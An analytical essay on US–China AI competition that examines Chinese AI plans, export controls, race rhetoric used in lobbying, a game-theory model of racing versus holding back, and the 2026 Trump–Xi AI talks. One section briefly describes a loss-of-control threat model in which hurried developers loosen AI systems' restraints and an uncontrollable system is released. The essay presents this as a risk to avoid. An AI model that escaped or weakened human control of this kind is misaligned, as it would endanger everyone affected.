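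| Document | AGI | Spreading the use of AI | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | A passing item in a list of research topics | Industry, public services, policing and defence | AI is "a new focus of international competition" |
| AI Plus, 2025 | Absent | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 | No rival named |
| Global Action Plan, 2025 | Absent | Help for poorer countries | No rival named, but opposes technology barriers |
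| Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Explore "pathways towards general AI" | AI Plus across the economy | "Fierce international competition" |

China uses the language of rivalry in the plans that direct its own officials, but emphasizes solidarity in the plan it wrote for foreigners. The domestic plans are better evidence of what the government wants, because provinces and ministries spend money based on them.

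### Does China want dominance too?

Chorzempa thinks the Chinese and American plans are strikingly alike. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, and he compares Trump's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance with Chinese military metaphors about storming fortified positions. In EUCLERA's translation, China seeks "a dominant position of technological development", but the Chinese phrase is closer to "seizing the commanding heights", a common expression in party documents. It clearly means getting ahead, but does not specify how far ahead or what China would do with its lead.

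The defence publisher Janes reports that China's Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which includes AI, autonomous weapons and networked information. This is evidence of an arms competition, but the American armed forces are seeking much the same capabilities, which can be used for defence as well as attack.

China's export controls on rare earths are stronger evidence, because they show how the government behaves when it controls a supply that other countries depend on. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Shortages soon stopped some car production in the United States and Europe. In October, Beijing announced much wider rules, under which some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made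 up as little as 0.1% of their value. These rules resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips, which Chinese diplomats had condemned for years.

Trump and Xi reached a truce three weeks later, in which China suspended the October rules and Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries. By Drezner's definition, this was a pure case of weaponised interdependence, since Beijing used its position to win a concession. Chinese officials describe their controls as lawful and defensive, and the controls did follow years of American ones. That explains their timing, but they also hurt companies that had done nothing to China, such as a carmaker in Germany that ran out of magnets.

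Chinese pressure on companies not to buy from Nvidia is harder to interpret. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip. Nvidia denied building any. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China.

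Beijing accepted less computing power in the short run for more independence in the long run, as a government would if it wanted its own chip industry to lead. A government that thought a few months' lead in AGI would decide the balance of power would take every good chip it could get and worry about Huawei's sales later. Beijing has not made this choice consistently, since it tolerates a large trade in smuggled chips.

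### Is China trying to build AGI first?

Some Chinese company leaders have said publicly that they want to build AGI, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Eddie Wu of Alibaba and the head of Z.ai. In September 2025 Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a first step towards superintelligence. If their companies succeeded, the government could use the result even if it had not planned for it.

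The Chinese government has written very little about AGI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, told DigiChina that the Five-Year Plan treats AGI as worth exploring but doesn't stake the future on it, and that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention it. She adds that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind. But the plan's scientific goals, in EUCLERA's translation, include building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which goes slightly further than she describes.

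In his testimony, Chan gives figures that show how much less Chinese companies spend than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. The gap is good evidence that Alibaba is not matching the American companies but weaker evidence that it doesn't want to, since Chan attributes the gap partly to export controls and scarce capital.

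Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that a serious state project to build AGI would require the government to gather computing power in one place, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to do so. The Five-Year Plan does include a similar-sounding project. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that the plan continues work on a national network to pool computing power and send jobs to data centres with spare capacity.

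Such a network would help a hospital or a car company run finished models cheaply. It would be of little use for training a frontier model, because long distances slow the links between chips. The plan also orders feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would suit training much better. The absence of a state project is weaker evidence than Transformer suggests. The American government has not pooled its country's chips either, and that doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic aren't trying to build AGI.

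Most of the China specialists these works quote think Beijing has other priorities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party asks "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals" in five years' time. On this view, AI is more like electricity than the atomic bomb. Graham Webster of Stanford says most Chinese discussion has no "epic, messianic narrative" about one laboratory reaching AGI and transforming humanity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says spreading AI through the economy suits China better than relying entirely on scale, because the country has fewer advanced chips and less capital but strong factories, plenty of industrial data and many competent engineers.

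In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026), Chan summed up China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". His fellow guest David Edelman, a former adviser to Obama, agreed that "race" is too simple a word but thought the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America, where he considered it largely a way to justify policies after the fact. Their views are compatible, since Chinese officials can feel strongly that they are competing with the United States while competing mainly over factories, robots, prices and chips.

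### Could Beijing hide its aims or change them?

Some Americans doubt that the restrained wording reflects China's real aims. Deng advised China to hide its strength and bide its time, and Rush Doshi argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that its leaders have followed a long-term strategy to displace American power. In technology policy, a good precedent for concealment is Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that had alarmed foreign governments. Officials stopped talking about it around 2018 but kept pursuing many of its goals.

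William Hannas and colleagues at CSET raised a subtler version of this worry in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025). They found that prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to general intelligence and prefer other routes, such as imitating the brain or giving AI a body. Americans who count only chips and language models could therefore miss a serious Chinese effort to build AGI. The warning about where to look is fair, but research on robots and brains doesn't show that Beijing is in a hurry or that these routes will work.

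China would find it very hard to hide a project on the American scale. The project would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which China does not have to spare, and a power supply that satellites could see. Hiding it would also mean that Beijing was giving thousands of its own officials the wrong instructions.

China's aim could change. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to take AGI seriously once its power became obvious, and the party has already shown that it can take an interest quickly. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for attention to general AI. In January 2025, Premier Li invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang, to a meeting held on the day the company released R1, when few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek.

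China has changed its mind about a decisive technology before. Mao called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in 1946, decided to build one in 1955 and had it by 1964. If his successors made a similar decision about AGI, they would probably have to take chips from Alibaba, Tencent and others and put them in one or two very large data centres, which foreign analysts would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

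## What calling it a race changes

China could still decide to build AGI as quickly as possible, perhaps partly because of American talk of a race. The word "race" implies a finish line, a single winner and a penalty for slowing down. Two countries that compete in aircraft can both spend an extra three months testing their planes without much worry, but the same delay can look like giving up if they think they are in a race.

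### How the word spread

A 2026 investigation by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. The consulting firm Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then paid for an article in *The Atlantic* that presented AI as a contest at least as important as the space race. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI also told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

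Altman wanted public money, but the same argument could support a request for fewer rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

Defence companies used the argument to ask for larger military budgets. Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same years, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, so it might have spent much of this money anyway.

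By September 2026 both sides of the dispute over chip controls were using the word "race". Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, as saying that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Schumer wanted Congress to pass bills to tighten chip controls. Industry groups answered that those bills would give AI supremacy to America's competitors.

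| Year | Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | National security commission | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI |
| 2022–2025 | Biden's officials | No advanced chips for China |
| 2024 | Opponents of a Californian safety bill | No compulsory safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | More data centres and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | David Sacks | American technology in use everywhere, with older chips for China |
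| 2026 | Schumer | Tighter chip controls |
| 2026 | Technology industry groups | No new chip controls |

People can use the race to argue for either selling chips to China or banning the sales, so calling the rivalry a race doesn't settle which to do. Someone who wants to win still has to work out whether Huawei could replace the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell. Talking about a race does help people get attention. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

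Transformer discloses its own interests in the subject. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that Transformer lists among the likely influences on Biden's chip policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The article's author holds a post at a journalism centre that the foundation also funds, and she based much of the article on an academic paper she wrote with Transformer's editor and two others. The article therefore promotes her own research, but it also criticises a view that its funder helped to spread, which is some evidence of independence.

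### The race as an argument against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

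Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he stressed was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. Congress has also resisted the race argument at times. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

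The argument probably has more influence over which rules politicians consider at all. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry, and participants dismissed other approaches to governing AI as anything from infeasible to "anti-American".

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now to win and plans to deal with the consequences later. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this makes sense only if the country keeps the lead it gains, the rules slow companies down considerably, and the country ends up safer overall.

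Abiri challenges the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The gap later widened again on at least one index, but the lead is still only a few months. That is too little to gain from giving up safety rules, unless AI research speeds up so much that a few months become decisive.

His evidence on the second assumption comes largely from environmental law, where researchers have found that regulation does little harm to competitiveness and can encourage innovation. The comparison is loose because nobody can yet measure an AI model's safety nearly as precisely as regulators can measure exhaust emissions, so AI rules could easily be more wasteful. China offers a more direct comparison, since its companies have stayed within months of their American rivals despite compulsory security assessments. But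 those assessments deal heavily with political content and may cost less than thorough safety tests would.

Abiri is most persuasive on the third assumption. If an American company releases a model that helps a terrorist design a virus, Americans are in danger whether or not their country leads in AI. He thinks Beijing and Washington make similar trade-offs. When Beijing completed its rules on generative AI in 2023, it dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Each government can then use the other's leniency to justify its own.

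### A claim can be self-interested and true

People who profit from a warning may still be right. Schumer earns nothing from chip controls, and some of the executives who talk about a race believe there is one. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have written the essay to attract investors, or he may have started the fund because he believed what he had written.

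Race language can also do some good. David Edelman, the former Obama adviser, told Hass and colleagues that the United States does very well, economically and politically, when it has a competitor, as it did with the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Congress created NASA and paid for a great deal of science education.

The Cold War also shows how a real rivalry can produce false claims. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Air Force and its suppliers stood to gain from that belief. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few of them and the United States was well ahead. Washington expanded its missile force anyway, and Moscow built a huge one over the following decade, probably partly in response.

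Talk of an AI race likewise mixes a real rivalry between companies with much weaker claims about the Chinese government's aims.

### A fiction that could come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, accepts that the two countries compete. But he calls it a "dangerous fiction" that China is racing to build superintelligence to dominate the world permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

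He worries that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced that term in 1948, using the example of a bank run. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because they do. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, also challenges the idea of a two-country arms race. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because believing it can make it true.

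With AI, the process would begin when American officials say that China is racing and act as if it is. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A Chinese leader who read this, and who already could not buy the best chips, might conclude that the United States was seeking the power to overthrow him. He would then have good reason to start his own project, which Americans would take as proof that China had been racing all along.

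One anecdote suggests this has begun on a small scale. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

After nine years of race talk, though, Beijing still has no visible crash programme to build AGI. The prophecy is much closer to coming true for chips, where American restrictions sped up China's push for self-reliance. This suggests that Beijing responds more to Washington's actions than to its rhetoric. But race talk helped to justify the restrictions, so their effects are hard to separate.

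### Three dangers of a race to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States would run three risks if it provoked China into a real race. The first is that it might lose. This alone is a weak argument against racing, because a country that stands still while its rival races will also lose. The risk counts against racing only if China would not otherwise be racing, which is what the three researchers think.

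The second risk is war. Faster military AI gives leaders less time to think in a crisis and might tempt a weaker state to automate its nuclear launch decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe they would win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that zero-sum thinking about AI raises the risk of a conflict, possibly over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues also see some reasons for calm. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

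The third risk is that humans lose control of the AI systems they build. A developer in a hurry has less time to work out how to make a system do what people want, and more reason to keep its methods secret and loosen the system's restraints. The number of developers also matters, because the least careful one may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

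Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued that a country with a "healthy lead" could give up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would let the United States gain that lead without attacking, and that the American government would choose to use it for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under control. Their criticism of that administration is fair, but a later president could have different priorities.

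They would rather have Washington share its safety research even if China offers nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so both could gain from sharing.

### Racing as a game

A simple game shows why beliefs about the prize matter so much. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race or to hold back, which here means testing each model thoroughly before building a stronger one. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each country.

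| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | 1 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

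If haste is dangerous, a country that races alone gets ahead, but with a system it may not be able to control, so racing alone is worth only 2. Holding back together is worth 3, so a country now does better to hold back if its rival does, though it should still race if its rival races. Each country's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back, and T the value of racing alone. Holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth Tq + (1 − q). For any T below 3, holding back is at least as good when:

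q ≥ 1 ÷ (4 − T)

| Value of racing alone (T) | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 2.8 | 83% |
| 4 | No probability is high enough |

Suppose each government thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back. When T, the payoff from racing while the other side holds back, is 2, the expected payoff is 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so both hold back and get 3. Then advisers persuade both governments that the winner will gain a little more, and T rises to 2.8. The expected payoff from racing is now 2.08, so both race and get 1, even though neither has become more hostile or less trusting of the other.

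Talk about how terrible it would be to lose has the same effect. If holding back alone is worth −2 instead of 0, and T is 2, the required probability rises from 50% to 75%.

The advisers might be right about the prize, in which case the government would be wrong to ignore them. But if they exaggerate it, they can lead both countries to race when both would otherwise have held back, which is what Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

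Sharing safety research could make a race safer but also more likely. If haste becomes less dangerous, racing alone becomes more attractive, and T in the game moves back towards 4. Sharing would still be worthwhile if the gain in safety were large enough.

Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make holding back sensible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever. A country that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, a country does no better by cheating. But if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, there would be no next round. Rivals who believe the race has a finish line therefore lose one of their main reasons for restraint.

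The game's numbers are invented, and it leaves out a lot. Companies build the models, governments only partly control them, and neither government can easily see whether the other is holding back. But the direction of the effect carries over to the real world, where holding back also takes more trust when the prize seems bigger.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump talked about a race far more than Biden had, but he also met Xi three times in 2026.

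Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that Trump and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) welcomed the meeting for bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggested that Xi was trying to buy time and delay new tariffs and export controls.

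When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House, which said that a new Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Yet Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), which in terms of the game means that he valued getting ahead more than mutual restraint.

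Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Earlier in the year he had written that the real threat to AI safety was any country other than the United States setting the global standard. By 10 November he was describing plans for the two countries to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

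Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department moved to restrict renting chips to Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", and he also wanted American companies to keep their lead.

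These talks are evidence against the strongest worry about race language, that it makes cooperation impossible. But they have not required either country to give up much. Nothing the two governments have announced would make a company train its models more slowly. The promise to keep a human involved in major attacks is a small concession, since few generals want a machine to start a war by itself. Neither government has explained how the promise will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

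A government that was secretly racing could have signed all of this. It would find it much harder to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres or to delay a model until both countries had tested it, so an offer to do either would be much stronger evidence of its intentions. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
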